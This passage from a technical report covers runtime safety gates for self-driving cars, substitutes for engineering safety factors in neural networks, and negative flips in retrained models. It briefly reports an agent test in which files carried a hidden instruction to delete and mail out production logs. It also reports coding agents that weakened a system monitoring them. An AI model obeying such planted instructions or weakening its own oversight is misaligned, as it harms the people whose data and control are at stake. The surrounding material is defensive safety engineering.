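The right-hand side is the probability that the certified set *Â* contains at least one bad action. A bad proposal can reach the brakes or steering only if it is in *Â*, so the left side cannot exceed the right. Whenever *Â* contains a bad action, a hostile planner with access to the true state can pick it, so the two sides are equal.

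The second part covers a whole journey of *T* decisions:

P(the car breaks its safety requirement) ≤ *α*₁ + *α*₂ + … + *α*ₜ + *η*, with *t* = *T*

Each *α* is an upper limit on the chance that the certified set contains a bad action at that decision. The limit has to hold for every planner and every history of the journey. The bound rests on two main assumptions:

- The planner has no other route to the actuators, and nothing it reports can loosen the certified set.
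- The maker has a valid design-time certificate. This is the proof that the car stays safe if it carries out only good proposals and otherwise uses the fallback, and *η* is the chance that the proof fails in practice.

The sets must also satisfy a technical condition on their mathematical form, which always holds when the planner has a finite list of actions. The planner does not appear in the bound, so the maker can replace it, even mid-journey, without changing the bound.

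The first part is an equivalence, so a gate that limits the risk of bad proposals for every possible planner must certify sets or do something equivalent. The second part gives only a sufficient condition for safety, because a car can carry out a bad proposal without harm if the lorry moves off or the brakes slow the car by more than 5 m/s². A system without certified sets may therefore be safe, but its maker needs another argument for that, probably one that depends on the planner.

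### How small the risk per decision must be

The sum in the second part grows quickly. At ten decisions a second, the car makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If the maker allows a total risk of one in a million per hour and assigns all of it to the gate, the risk allowed per decision is 10⁻⁶ / 36,000, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹. Even a gate that went wrong once in a million decisions would give an hourly bound of 3.6%.

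Adding up the risk of each decision can overstate the total. If dirt on a sensor makes its range of distances wrong for ten seconds, the sum counts that one fault about a hundred times. The maker can instead bound the chance, which Wan and colleagues call *Γ*, that the measured ranges exclude the true state at any point in the hour. The total bound is then *Γ* + *η*, plus a term for any errors in the gate's own calculation. A gate that uses a fixed calculation instead of random simulations can avoid that last term, so that all the statistical risk lies in estimating the state.

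The estimate has to be correct for every quantity at the same time. If the gate tracks 13 quantities, such as the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and gives each a separate 95% range, then with independent errors all 13 ranges are correct together only 51% of the time. To get 95% for the whole set without assuming independence, each range has to be correct about 99.6% of the time.

These figures matter for upgrades because the theorem assumes that the planner, however good it is, will exploit every mistake the gate makes. If the best gate the maker can build is wrong once in 10,000 hours, the gate alone can't meet a target of one in a million. The maker may still reach the target because the planner rarely proposes anything bad, but then the safety argument depends partly on that planner's record, and the maker has to revisit the argument when replacing the planner.

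### Seven controllers behind one filter

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) tested the swap with software agents in a simulated file system. Its filter described each situation using a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent had write permission and whether it had obtained confirmation. From 4,000 logged runs of one scripted agent, the filter estimated how each action changes these facts. It then calculated the highest probability of harm that any controller could cause within ten steps, and kept forbidding actions until that probability fell below 5%.

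The scripted agent behaved well, so the logs contained no accidents. The filter therefore assigned the worst-case risk to any action the logs did not cover. A simpler filter without this assumption used the same logs and certified a risk of zero, but an adversarial controller then caused harm every time.

Baheri and Wei put seven controllers behind the unchanged filter. One was the scripted agent, and the other six were three sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, each run at two randomness settings. In about a quarter of the runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete production logs and mail them out. None of the 1,050 runs with the filter ended in harm. Without it, the share that did ranged from 0% to 84.7%, depending on the controller.

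The controllers differed greatly in usefulness. The largest model, at the less random setting, completed 55.3% of tasks with or without the filter. The filter raised the middle model's completion rate from 3.3% to 38.7%, because the model went back and asked for confirmation after the filter blocked it from skipping that step. At the same setting, the smallest model never completed a task.

This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but it is far from enough to show a risk as low as one in a million. Zero failures in 1,050 runs is compatible with an average failure rate of up to 0.29% at 95% confidence, and any stronger claim depends on the proof. Baheri and Wei also say that the environment, the interface, the permissions, the chosen facts and the definition of harm must stay the same when the model changes. When they removed the fact about confirmation, a statistical check showed that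 the remaining facts no longer predicted the effects of actions properly in 4 of the 7 cases it could test. The check can expose a bad choice of facts, but passing it does not prove that the choice is good.

### When two states look alike

A gate can certify only what its sensors can distinguish. Suppose it is foggy, and the road ahead is either clear or blocked by a stationary lorry 41 m away. Holding 20 m/s is fine only if the road is clear. The gate's camera reports "clear" 90% of the time when the road is clear and 30% of the time when it is blocked.

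The difference between these two percentages, 0.6, is the distinguishability *δ* of the two states. In general, *δ* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any set of readings. It is 0 if the readings are equally likely in both states and 1 if the readings always separate them. Wan and colleagues prove that every gate obeys

*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

where *α* is the chance that the gate's certified set contains a bad action when the lorry is there, and *β* is the chance that the gate refuses to let the car hold its speed when the road is clear. The reason is simple. A gate that permits the action with probability 1 − *β* on a clear road must permit it with probability at least 1 − *β* − *δ* on the blocked one, because its readings differ by no more than *δ*.

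With this camera, *α* and *β* must add up to at least 0.4. A gate that accepts every "clear" report has *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.1, exactly at the limit. To lower the risk *α* to 0.001 using a single camera report, the gate could accept only one in 300 "clear" reports, and the car could hold its speed on only 0.3% of clear roads. More readings help if their errors are independent, but not if fog makes the two states look identical, because *δ* is then 0 however many readings the camera takes.

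The car can still be safe without knowing which state it is in. The engineers might rule out the lorry in advance, for example by running the car on a closed track. The gate might permit only actions that are safe in both states, which here means braking at 2.5 m/s² or more. Or the fallback can take over. Similarly, when the vision system cannot identify an object 100 m ahead, the National Academies committee recommends that the car slow down as it approaches, to gain time to recognise the object.

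Being able to tell two states apart may not be enough either. Stopping distance depends on the road's grip as well as the car's speed. A perfect distance sensor could distinguish a lorry 60 m away on a dry road from one 45 m away on ice, but if nothing measures grip, the gate has no lower limit on how hard the car can brake, so it cannot certify holding speed at either distance. Wan, Du and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority*. In one of their examples, the best plan for telling two states apart devotes all its measurements to one quantity, while the best plan for certifying actions devotes about 63% to that quantity and 37% to another. A carmaker who wants the gate to permit more should therefore improve whichever measurement limits what it can certify.

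### Why perception is harder to swap than planning

If the gate gets its distances from the perception module, that module's errors are part of *Γ*, so the maker needs a new estimate of *Γ* whenever it replaces the module. The maker can replace the planner without changing the safety argument, even if both components are neural networks retrained in the same week.

Suppose a retrained module measures distance better on average but occasionally places a lorry 3 m too far away, while the gate is still designed for errors of at most 1.5 m. The car is travelling at 20 m/s and the lorry is 41.5 m away, but the module reports 44.5 m. The gate subtracts 1.5 m and calculates that at least 43 m remain. Holding speed requires 42 m, so the gate permits it. At the next check, the car is 39.5 m from the lorry and needs 40 m to stop, so even full braking ends in a collision at about 2 m/s. The gate applied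 its rules correctly, but the retrained module's error exceeded the 1.5 m limit on which those rules depend.

Real cars rarely have a single, clearly separated perception module. The architecture that the National Academies committee describes as typical has eight separate computer-vision components, which send their outputs to fusion and mapping software that may also be learned. In an end-to-end network, perception and planning share weights, so any retraining of the planner could change the object list that a gate takes from the network. The maker could instead give the gate its own perception software and keep that software frozen while retraining the rest of the system.

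*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar distinction. If an independent barrier protects against a hazard, engineers mainly need to recheck the barrier when its sensing coverage, timing or operating conditions change. But a new planner can change those conditions indirectly. If it follows other vehicles more closely, or takes the car through junctions that the old planner avoided, the cameras will see things from new distances and angles. An error range calibrated on the old planner's journeys may then not hold on the new planner's, even though the perception module is unchanged. Wan and colleagues' theorem excludes such ranges because it requires error limits that hold for every planner.

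The planner and the gate can also fail together if they share sensors. If low sun hides the lorry from the only camera, the planner proposes to continue and the gate allows it, because both programs read the same image. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes this problem for shared cameras, maps and internal representations, and recommends that safety layers use partly independent evidence. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a shared sensing or timing fault can invalidate both the gate's permission and the fallback's assumptions.

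Shared faults matter most to a maker who relies on the planner and the gate to catch each other's mistakes. Suppose each misses one lorry in 10,000. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss one lorry in 100 million. If half of the gate's misses come from a camera fault that also blinds the planner, both miss at least one in 20,000. The theorem's bound doesn't multiply the two rates, so it is unaffected, but it has to include every camera fault in *Γ*.

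Engineers can measure how often a sensor goes wrong by chance and include that rate in the budget. But an attacker who controls the gate's measurements can falsify them exactly when the car most needs to brake. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* concludes that a rate can no longer describe the failure, so an allowance for random errors gives no protection against an attacker.

### Routes around the gate

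The safety argument assumes that the planner can reach the actuators only through the gate, and someone has to enforce that. If the planner can sometimes command the brakes or steering directly, the gate has no effect on those occasions, and the risk depends on the planner again. One way to prevent this is to isolate the network from the gate, as Nesti and colleagues did on their pendulum and rover. Separation can be harder for software agents, because an agent that edits code may be able to edit its safeguards. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened parts of a system that monitored them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

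A gate can also let the planner bypass its check by relying on what the planner reports. Suppose the gate skips the check when the planner's confidence exceeds 99%, to save computing time. A retrained planner that always reported confidence above 99% would never be checked. The gate can safely use confidence to become stricter, however. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) extends a certified filter to intervene more when confidence is low, but never less than the certified filter would. If the planner overstates its confidence, the car loses only the extra caution.

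### What a new planner can still change

*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) is more cautious than Wan and colleagues. It calls for detection errors, response delays and the chance of recovery to be checked together whenever the learned policy, the monitor or the backup controller changes. The disagreement is mostly about what the maker has proved. A new planner does not affect the gate's limits if they hold for every planner, but the joint checks are necessary if engineers measured the gate's detection errors with the old planner driving, as is probably usual today. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* suggests a compromise in which an update that respects the agreed interface may need only local checks, while one that moves the boundary between components can invalidate several claims.

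A worse planner also makes the fallback take over more often. Suppose each takeover is a sudden stop with a one in ten million chance of a rear-end collision. If the risk budget is one in a million per hour, two takeovers an hour use a fifth of it, and twenty use twice the budget. The design-time certificate is supposed to cover every planner, including one that triggers the fallback constantly. If it doesn't, the maker has to limit the rate of takeovers and check that the new planner stays within the limit.

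Finally, a gate protects only against the faults it was designed to check for. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car whose planner sometimes skipped required checkpoints, entered restricted zones or used up its travel budget. Gates that checked only for driving hazards, including a version of Simplex, detected none of these faults in 108 runs each. A gate that also predicted whether the car could still finish its mission raised the success rate from 0.44 to 0.73. A carmaker with a good collision gate may be able to swap planners without worrying about collisions, but it still has to check whether the new planner gets people to their destinations.

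## What takes the place of physical safety margins

The gate in the motorway car depends on allowances that someone must choose, such as how inaccurate a distance reading may be and how weakly the brakes may work. Engineers who build bridges and boilers face similar unknowns and usually make the structure stronger than they expect to need. A neural network has no physical strength to increase, so a maker who installs one needs another kind of safety margin.

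### Why a safety factor works

A safety factor is the load that would break a part divided by the load that engineers expect it to carry. Suppose engineers expect each steel hanger of a bridge to carry 1,000 kN, roughly the weight of 100 tonnes, and choose bars that break at 2,000 kN. The safety factor is 2. If the load turned out 50% higher than expected and the steel 25% weaker, the load and the bar's strength would both be 1,500 kN, and the bar would be just at its limit. The safety margin is the breaking load minus the expected load, which is 1,000 kN in this design.

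Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, lists five sources of failure that engineers use safety factors to cover: higher loads than foreseen, worse materials than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the part fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Loads and materials have probability distributions, but engineers rarely have enough data about the extremes. Suppose the load on the hanger has a standard deviation of 150 kN and its strength has one of 100 kN. The strength exceeds the load by 1,000 kN on average, and this gap has a standard deviation of about 180 kN. If the gap follows a normal distribution, the hanger breaks in about one case in 70 million. If it follows a logistic distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has thicker tails, the hanger breaks in about one case in 24,000. Results from a modest number of test bars could fit either curve, and Hansson gives this kind of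 ambiguity as a major reason engineers often use safety factors instead of probabilities.

Errors of theory are even harder to handle, because a calculation can't easily correct for the possibility that it is wrong. Doorn and Hansson's *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (2011) concludes that probabilistic analysis and safety factors complement each other, and that safety factors are indispensable for dangers that can't be assigned meaningful probabilities.

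One number can cover so much because engineers know how steel behaves. The force a bar can carry is proportional to its cross-section. The bar stretches smoothly, by about 1% more for 1% more load, until it yields at a known point. Engineers can measure how much strength varies by pulling bars from the same batch until they break. A thicker bar of the same steel will also hold any load that a thinner one holds, so more strength means more safety.

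### What a neural network lacks

Much of this fails for the network that finds lorries in the car's camera images. No equation relates the density of fog to the size of a distance error. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) explains that such networks capture statistical dependencies between inputs and outputs without a concise set of underlying principles. Smoothness fails too. The network's output may be a continuous function of the pixels, but in places it is so steep that a change no person would notice makes the network mistake a lorry for open road.

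Engineers can still measure scatter, but only for inputs like the ones they test. *Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo et al., 2024) shows how quickly the number of cases grows. It describes a network, developed with Airbus, that takes 26 features of an aircraft's structure and loads. Covering every combination of high and low values would take 2²⁶, or about 67 million, examples, and ten values per feature would take 10²⁶. The network predicts reserve factors, which measure how close the structure is to six kinds of failure. If it overestimates one, the aircraft has a smaller safety margin than its designers believe, and may have none.

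The network also has no quantity that provides a safety margin the way extra thickness does in a bar. Its confidence is not a reliable substitute. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes most neural networks as significantly over-confident, and *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a test case in which a perception system's confidence rose and then dropped, when safe driving required it to stay consistent. Average accuracy doesn't provide a margin either, because a more accurate version can still introduce negative flips, which are errors on inputs the earlier version handled correctly.

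The comparison with physical engineering comes from work on what that field calls safety reserves. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, sorted 24 principles into inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, applied these categories to learned systems. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, then gave safety reserves a mathematical form, in which training tries to keep down

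the largest value, over all conditions *θ*, of *R*(*h*, *θ*) / *R*\*(*θ*)

Here *R*(*h*, *θ*) is the expected loss of model *h* in conditions *θ*, and *R*\*(*θ*) is the loss of the best model for those conditions. Suppose the chosen model misreads 1.2% of images in clear weather and 6% in fog, while the best possible model for each condition misreads 1% and 4%, respectively. The ratios are 1.2 in clear weather and 1.5 in fog, so training would focus on reducing the model's errors in fog.

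This is a sensible way to train a model when nobody knows how much fog there will be, but it doesn't provide a safety factor in the bridge engineer's sense, which compares a bar's strength with its load. This ratio compares a model with the best available model, so even a ratio of 1 would allow a 4% error rate in fog. It also covers only the conditions that engineers thought to include in *θ*. According to the National Academies, a model fitted to withstand every condition may be so conservative that it performs poorly.

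Other methods replace parts of what the safety factor did.

### Margins in metres and degrees

The most direct substitute is to keep the margin in a physical quantity outside the network, where the same physics still applies. Suppose a learned controller runs a chemical reactor whose contents decompose at 200 °C. The temperature can rise another 12 °C after emergency cooling starts, and the thermometer may read 3 °C too low. A conventional trip must therefore start the cooling by the time the thermometer reads 185 °C, and engineers might set it at 180 °C to leave 5 °C for anything they overlooked. The engineers can retrain the controller without changing these numbers, provided the thermometer, the cooling and the way the reactor heats up stay within the assumed limits.

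For cars, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of distance rules called responsibility-sensitive safety, or RSS. The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. RSS turns the legal duty of care into mathematics, starting from common-sense rules such as not hitting anyone from behind and taking care where visibility is poor. The minimum gap to a car ahead is

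*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

or zero if this is negative. The rear car travels at *v*, may accelerate at up to *a* during its response time *ρ*, and then brakes at *b* or more. The car ahead travels at *w* and brakes at no more than *B*. With the figures used earlier for the stationary lorry, *w* is zero and the gap is the familiar 42.8 m. If the lorry is also doing 20 m/s and can brake at no more than 8 m/s², the last term subtracts 25 m and the gap falls to 17.8 m.

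The rule works like the Simplex gate. While the gap is at least *d*, the rear car may drive as it likes. When the gap falls below *d*, it must respond within *ρ* and brake at *b* or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that guaranteeing safety is impossible without assumptions about other vehicles. A car surrounded on a motorway cannot stop the others from driving into it, so RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause a crash.

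Most of the argument is therefore about the parameters. If the carmaker assumes a lorry can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the gap grows from 17.8 to 22.8 m. If it assumes the lorry can stop instantly, the gap is back to 42.8 m and traffic hardly flows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set reasonable values, which would make the acceptable risk a public decision. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes RSS as widely adopted and its distances as intentionally conservative.

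They are conservative only while the assumptions hold. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found a gap in the formula itself. Suppose both cars are doing 25 m/s and the rear car has much better brakes. It would stop sooner than the car ahead, so the formula gives a minimum distance of zero. But the rear car needs half a second to respond, and during that time it closes on a car that is already braking. Their corrected formula requires 1.4 m in one such case.

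Ice causes a bigger problem. Koopman and colleagues calculate that, at the same speed, a car with good grip needs about 40 m behind another car with good grip, but a car on ice may need 727 m if the car ahead is on a good surface. A single worst-case rule would therefore put more than 700 m between cars on a dry summer day. They instead divide the operational design domain into many small ones, such as "flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 mph", and prove a safe following distance for each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right domain, so they suggest acting cautiously on indirect evidence, for example by switching to an icy domain before a bridge in near-freezing weather even if no ice is visible.

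A distance margin also doesn't help if the car fails to detect the vehicle ahead. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that RSS cannot guarantee its first rule in that case. The margin handles braking well, but it depends on learned perception, which remains unproved.

### Proving that small changes make no difference

A robustness radius addresses the lack of smoothness. It is a distance around one input within which a proof shows that the network's answer stays the same. For an image *x* and a network *f*, the radius is *r* if

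*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x*′ within distance *r* of *x*

If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255 and the radius is 2 levels, changing any or all of the pixels by up to 2 levels each cannot stop the network from recognising the lorry. Testing could never establish this, because there are far too many combinations of changes to try.

The proof takes a lot of computation because many units in a typical network output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. If a unit's input could be either negative or positive within the radius, the verification program may have to consider both cases. Thirty such units can produce 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion. Good programs rule out most of them early, but the National Academies committee says the computation still grows exponentially with the number of successive splits into cases. The committee found that the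 leading methods had been tested on collections of small images, such as handwritten digits, and that even small versions of common image networks were difficult to verify. It considered scaling the existing methods to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, infeasible.

The proof has two limitations besides size. It shows that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the network classifies a lorry as clear road, a large radius means only that it will keep doing so when the image changes slightly. Each radius also applies to only one image, so a manufacturer that proves a radius for each of 10,000 test images has no proof for the next image from the camera, unless the car can repeat the calculation while driving.

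Realistic changes are often far outside the radius as well. If a white lorry moves one pixel sideways against a dark road, the pixels along its edge may change by 200 levels. Fog changes nearly every pixel in the image. The committee sees promise in training a generative model to imitate changes such as weather and then verifying the network against those changes. That would cover more realistic conditions, but only as accurately as the generative model imitates them.

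Robustness proofs are more useful for a small network that takes a few physical quantities than for one that takes an image. If a learned speed controller receives only distance and speed, engineers may be able to prove that it brakes for every distance from 30 to 45 m and every speed from 18 to 22 m/s. These ranges have a physical meaning, and engineers can run the same proof again after retraining.

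### Error bounds from recorded errors

Conformal prediction uses the measured errors of a network where a physical safety margin uses the measured scatter of steel bars. It gives a bound that a new error will exceed with no more than a chosen probability, whatever the shape of the error distribution. For image labels, the result is a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The National Academies committee reproduces an example in which the method is set to include the right label 99% of the time, and the sets for three pictures of squirrels all contain the right label, "fox squirrel".

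For the car, the carmaker can approach stationary lorries on a test track, measure the true distances with surveying equipment, and record how much the perception module overestimates each one. It keeps 999 of these errors, none from the training data, and sorts them from smallest to largest. With *n* errors and an allowed miss rate *α*, the bound is the *k*th smallest error, where

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

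For 999 errors and a 1% miss rate, *k* is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. If the next error comes from the same conditions as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 990th smallest of the old errors only if it lands in one of the last ten places, which has a 1% chance.

If the 990th smallest error is 3.1 m, the gate adds 3.1 m to the switching distance, raising it from 42.8 to 45.9 m. This looks much like a traditional safety margin, and calculating it requires no understanding of the network. It also covers missed lorries if the maker counts each one as an infinite error. The bound stays finite with up to nine misses among the 999 cases, but with ten the 990th smallest error is infinite and no switching distance is enough.

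The 1% miss rate is an average over all the sets of 999 errors that the maker might have collected. For any one set, the true miss rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. The 1% is also an average over conditions. If 5% of readings come from dusk and the bound fails on a fifth of those, the overall miss rate can still be 1% if the bound never fails in daylight. The maker can calibrate separately for dusk, but it then needs about a thousand errors from dusk, and about as many from every other condition it calibrates separately.

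The method fails when conditions change, because a new error is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. Suppose the carmaker calibrated in clear weather and 5% of the car's readings now come from fog. In the worst case, the bound fails on all of them, and the miss rate rises from 1% to about 6%. The maker could not detect this from the original 999 errors. Retraining has a similar effect even in the same weather, because the recorded errors came from the old network. The National Academies committee notes that a car can observe a nearby vehicle's true path within seconds of predicting it, so the maker could keep adjusting the bound for such predictions in service, but only after the first bad ones.

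Even without any shift, a 1% miss rate per reading is far higher than aviation standards allow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a target for self-driving cars of one fatality in a billion hours, based partly on those standards. At ten readings a second, a 1% miss rate means 360 misses an hour. Most would be harmless, but for the bound alone to meet the target, the miss rate could be only about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per reading. Conformal prediction needs at least 1/*α* − 1 measured errors to give any finite bound, which here means about 36 trillion. Collecting them at ten a second would take a billion hours of driving.

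Averaging several readings would help if their errors were independent. Koopman and colleagues doubt that this can reach a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, because a car has to react too quickly to collect enough readings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead combine separate sensing systems, and calculate that about 100,000 hours of data would be enough. That figure depends on the systems failing independently, but a shared camera or a low sun can make them fail together.

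### Recognising inputs outside the approved conditions

Robustness proofs and error bounds hold only for certain inputs, so the car needs some way to tell when an input is not one of these. Valentin gives an example from aviation, in which a network uses a camera image from an aircraft on a runway to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it points. The network has to work up to 10 m to either side and 15° in either direction, and should reject any image from outside that range.

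If the system perfectly rejected inputs from outside the range, the designers would only have to show that the network is accurate inside it. But the network may be the only source of the aircraft's position. If it was trained on images taken within 10 m of the centreline, it might place an aircraft that is 14 m away, and so outside the range, at 9 m. A satellite receiver could check the position separately, but it would not help with unfamiliar lighting or objects on the runway. Valentin says nobody can fully define the limits for those conditions in advance.

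Many classifiers signal these cases through low confidence, treating inputs close to their decision boundary as doubtful. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that this is reasonable where there are many training examples. Where there are none, the position of the boundary reflects the model's design more than any evidence, so the classifier can be confident and wrong about an unfamiliar input far from the boundary. The two researchers recommend sending rare combinations of features to a person regardless of confidence. This can work for a loan application or a medical scan, but a system that has to act within milliseconds can only respond automatically, for example by stopping.

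Even a good detector forces a trade-off. Suppose the car meets an unfamiliar situation once in 100 hours and the detector misses 5% of them. The car will drive through one without warning every 2,000 hours on average. If the detector also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of ordinary readings, it will raise 36 an hour. The maker could require five alarms in a row before acting, but waiting for the other four takes 0.4 seconds, in which the car travels 8 m at 20 m/s. If the fallback depends on the alarm, the switching distance has to grow by at least that much.

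These rates come from tests on unfamiliar inputs that the maker collected, and for the reasons given earlier, they may not apply to others. Detection has the weakest guarantee of the five substitutes, and it is the one the error bounds depend on most.

### Keeping a physics model in the deciding role

A maker can also leave the safety decision to a physics-based model and use learning elsewhere. Such a model can often predict conditions that have never occurred, because its equations remain valid beyond the data that engineers used to check them. Its guarantee holds as long as the equations include every relevant mechanism and the input measurements are correct.

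Nuclear power has the most explicit discussion of this. In October 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published an assessment of whether its rules could accommodate AI. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, interpret the assessment to mean that safety-significant roles should use physics-based models. The summary in NEI Magazine, a trade publication, is narrower. It says the rules call for physics-based models for emergency core cooling, which keeps fuel from overheating in an accident, and for fracture toughness, a metal's resistance to cracking. Elsewhere the rules generally leave the method of calculation open. In the assessment, the NRC also asks for designs that actively identify inputs very different from the development data, so it doesn't rely on physics alone.

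The NRC may not turn this into a general rule soon. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) listed new rulemaking among the group's less desirable options, behind several kinds of guidance. The assessment's recommendations included guidance on testing for rare events and on fail-safe design.

Grosvenor and colleagues, who work for a company that builds such systems, apply the idea broadly. In their software, learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks each one against hard limits, and a validated physics program confirms the result. They argue that a model's own confidence cannot replace the physics check, because it shares the model's blind spots. When their software set up airflow simulations for aircraft shapes it had not seen before, the share that reached a stable solution rose from under 1% to 74%. A bad setup wastes computing time, but the physics program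 still calculates the flow. Their reactor application is less mature, and several parts remain research targets.

A physics model can also include a learned component. Argonne National Laboratory describes a method for reactors with passive safety, which rely on natural processes such as the flow of heat instead of pumps and valves. Engineers write the equations from physical laws, and a learned model estimates the unknown parameters from small disturbances during normal operation. After checking that the result fits the measurements, they use it to predict how an accident would unfold, with an uncertainty band. If the limit were 700 °C and the band for the peak temperature ran from 600 to 660 °C, the margin would be at least 40 °C, with the probability assigned to the band.

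This method can learn from a reactor that has never had an accident, unlike a network trained on accidents. It works only because the same mechanisms govern these reactors in normal operation and in an emergency. If an accident set off a process that the equations omit, such as a blocked channel, the uncertainty band could be narrow and wrong. So far the method has mostly used simple reactor models, which makes the uncertainty larger than it might be.

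Regulators are still working out how to judge such designs. For the NRC's *AI Tabletop Exercise with Argonne and Sandia National Laboratories* (2025), Argonne provided a mock AI application for a system that purifies liquid sodium, with physics-based diagnosis of faulty components and sensors. Because the application was a mock-up, the exercise is better evidence of how a regulator might review this approach than of how well the approach works.

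### How the five fit together

None of these methods does everything a safety factor does for a steel bar, but they fail in different ways.

| Substitute | What it guarantees | Main assumption | Typical failure | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical margin | Enough distance, temperature or load in reserve | Limits on braking, heating and sensor error hold | Ice, or a lorry the car never detects | Keep it, but recheck any error limit that depends on the network |
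| Robustness radius | Same answer for all small changes to an input | The proof covers the changes that occur | A stable wrong answer, or fog | Repeat the proof |
| Conformal bound | Errors exceed the bound at no more than a chosen average rate | New errors resemble the recorded ones | New weather or a new network | Collect new errors |
| Out-of-domain detection | Only a measured detection rate on test cases | Real surprises resemble the test cases | An unfamiliar input that looks familiar | Test the detector again |
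| Retained physics model | Correct predictions wherever its equations hold | No important mechanism is missing | An omitted process or a wrong measurement | Keep it, but check any parameters that were learned |

The physical margin and the physics model are the most valuable for upgrades because a maker can often keep both while retraining everything else. Products that control no machinery can sometimes use a similar limit. For example, ordinary software could enforce a spending cap on an AI agent that orders supplies.

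In the motorway car, the braking formula gives a switching distance of 42.8 m for a stationary lorry, and the clear-weather conformal bound of 3.1 m raises it to 45.9 m. If the car enters fog, the detector raises an alarm and the gate stops using the clear-weather bound. The maker has calibrated separately in fog, where the bound is 6 m and the sensors detect lorries dependably only within 30 m. The car therefore has to slow down until its switching distance, including the 6 m, is at most 30 m. With the same brakes, this limits its speed to about 14.8 m/s, or 53 km/h. The conformal bound covers the size of the errors, the detector determines which bound applies, and the braking formula uses that bound to calculate the speed limit.

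*VLM-CASE* (2026) combines similar elements in one formula. It uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to adapt an RSS distance to the surroundings. The braking term depends on the road's friction coefficient, and another term adds distance when visibility is poor. For a car travelling at 20 m/s on packed snow with a coefficient of 0.3, the formula gives a distance of about 71 m from a stationary lorry, before any allowance for visibility. With plausible settings, moderately poor visibility might add 2 or 3 m.

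The friction estimate is the weak point. If the learned model estimated the coefficient at 0.5, the calculated distance would be about 44 m, 27 m too short, and the visibility allowance would be far too small to cover the difference. As with a planner's confidence, it is safer to let the learned model lengthen the distance but never shorten it below a value based on other sources, such as a thermometer and a weather report. On a cold dry day the car would then leave more room than it needs, much as most bridge hangers carry far less than they could.

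## Comparing the new version with the old

Physical margins limit the harm a retrained network can do, but the carmaker still has to find out where the new version does worse than the old one. Comparing their average accuracy on the same recorded cases is not enough, because a higher average can hide negative flips, which are cases that only the old version gets right.

### A hundred new errors behind a better average

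Suppose the maker has retrained the network that recognises obstacles and tests both versions on 10,000 recorded cases. The old version gets 94% right and the new one 96%. The cases divide like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 100 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 300 |

The new version fixes 300 cases and breaks 100, but the accuracy figures show only the net gain of 200. A quarter of its 400 errors are ones the old version did not make. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as

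NFR = (cases the old version gets right and the new version gets wrong) / (all cases)

which here is 100/10,000, or 1%.

The two accuracies don't determine this rate. Between none and all of the new version's 400 errors could be new, so the rate could be anywhere from 0 to 4%. If the two versions made their mistakes independently, it would be 94% × 4%, or 3.76%. Yan and colleagues divide the measured rate by this figure to compare models of different accuracy, which gives 27% in the example. Other researchers count flips as a share of the cases the old version got right, here 1.06%. Because that choice would double the rate for an old version that was right only half the time, a flip rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

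A new error can do more harm than an old one of the same kind, because people and software have adapted to the old version. A driver may have learned that the car brakes late for motorcycles, but not that the new version brakes late for vans. Yan and colleagues also warn that a changed classifier can break the software that processes its output.

### Weighting flips and counting them by scenario

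The 1% rate counts every flip equally. Suppose that in 95 of the 100 flips the car now brakes for a harmless shadow, and in the other five it misses a stationary lorry. Suppose also that all 300 improvements are needless stops that no longer happen. If the maker counts a missed lorry as 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the flips add 5,095 points of harm and the improvements remove 300. By that measure, the more accurate version is much worse. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the maker should set them before seeing the results. Engineers should examine each missed lorry whatever the total.

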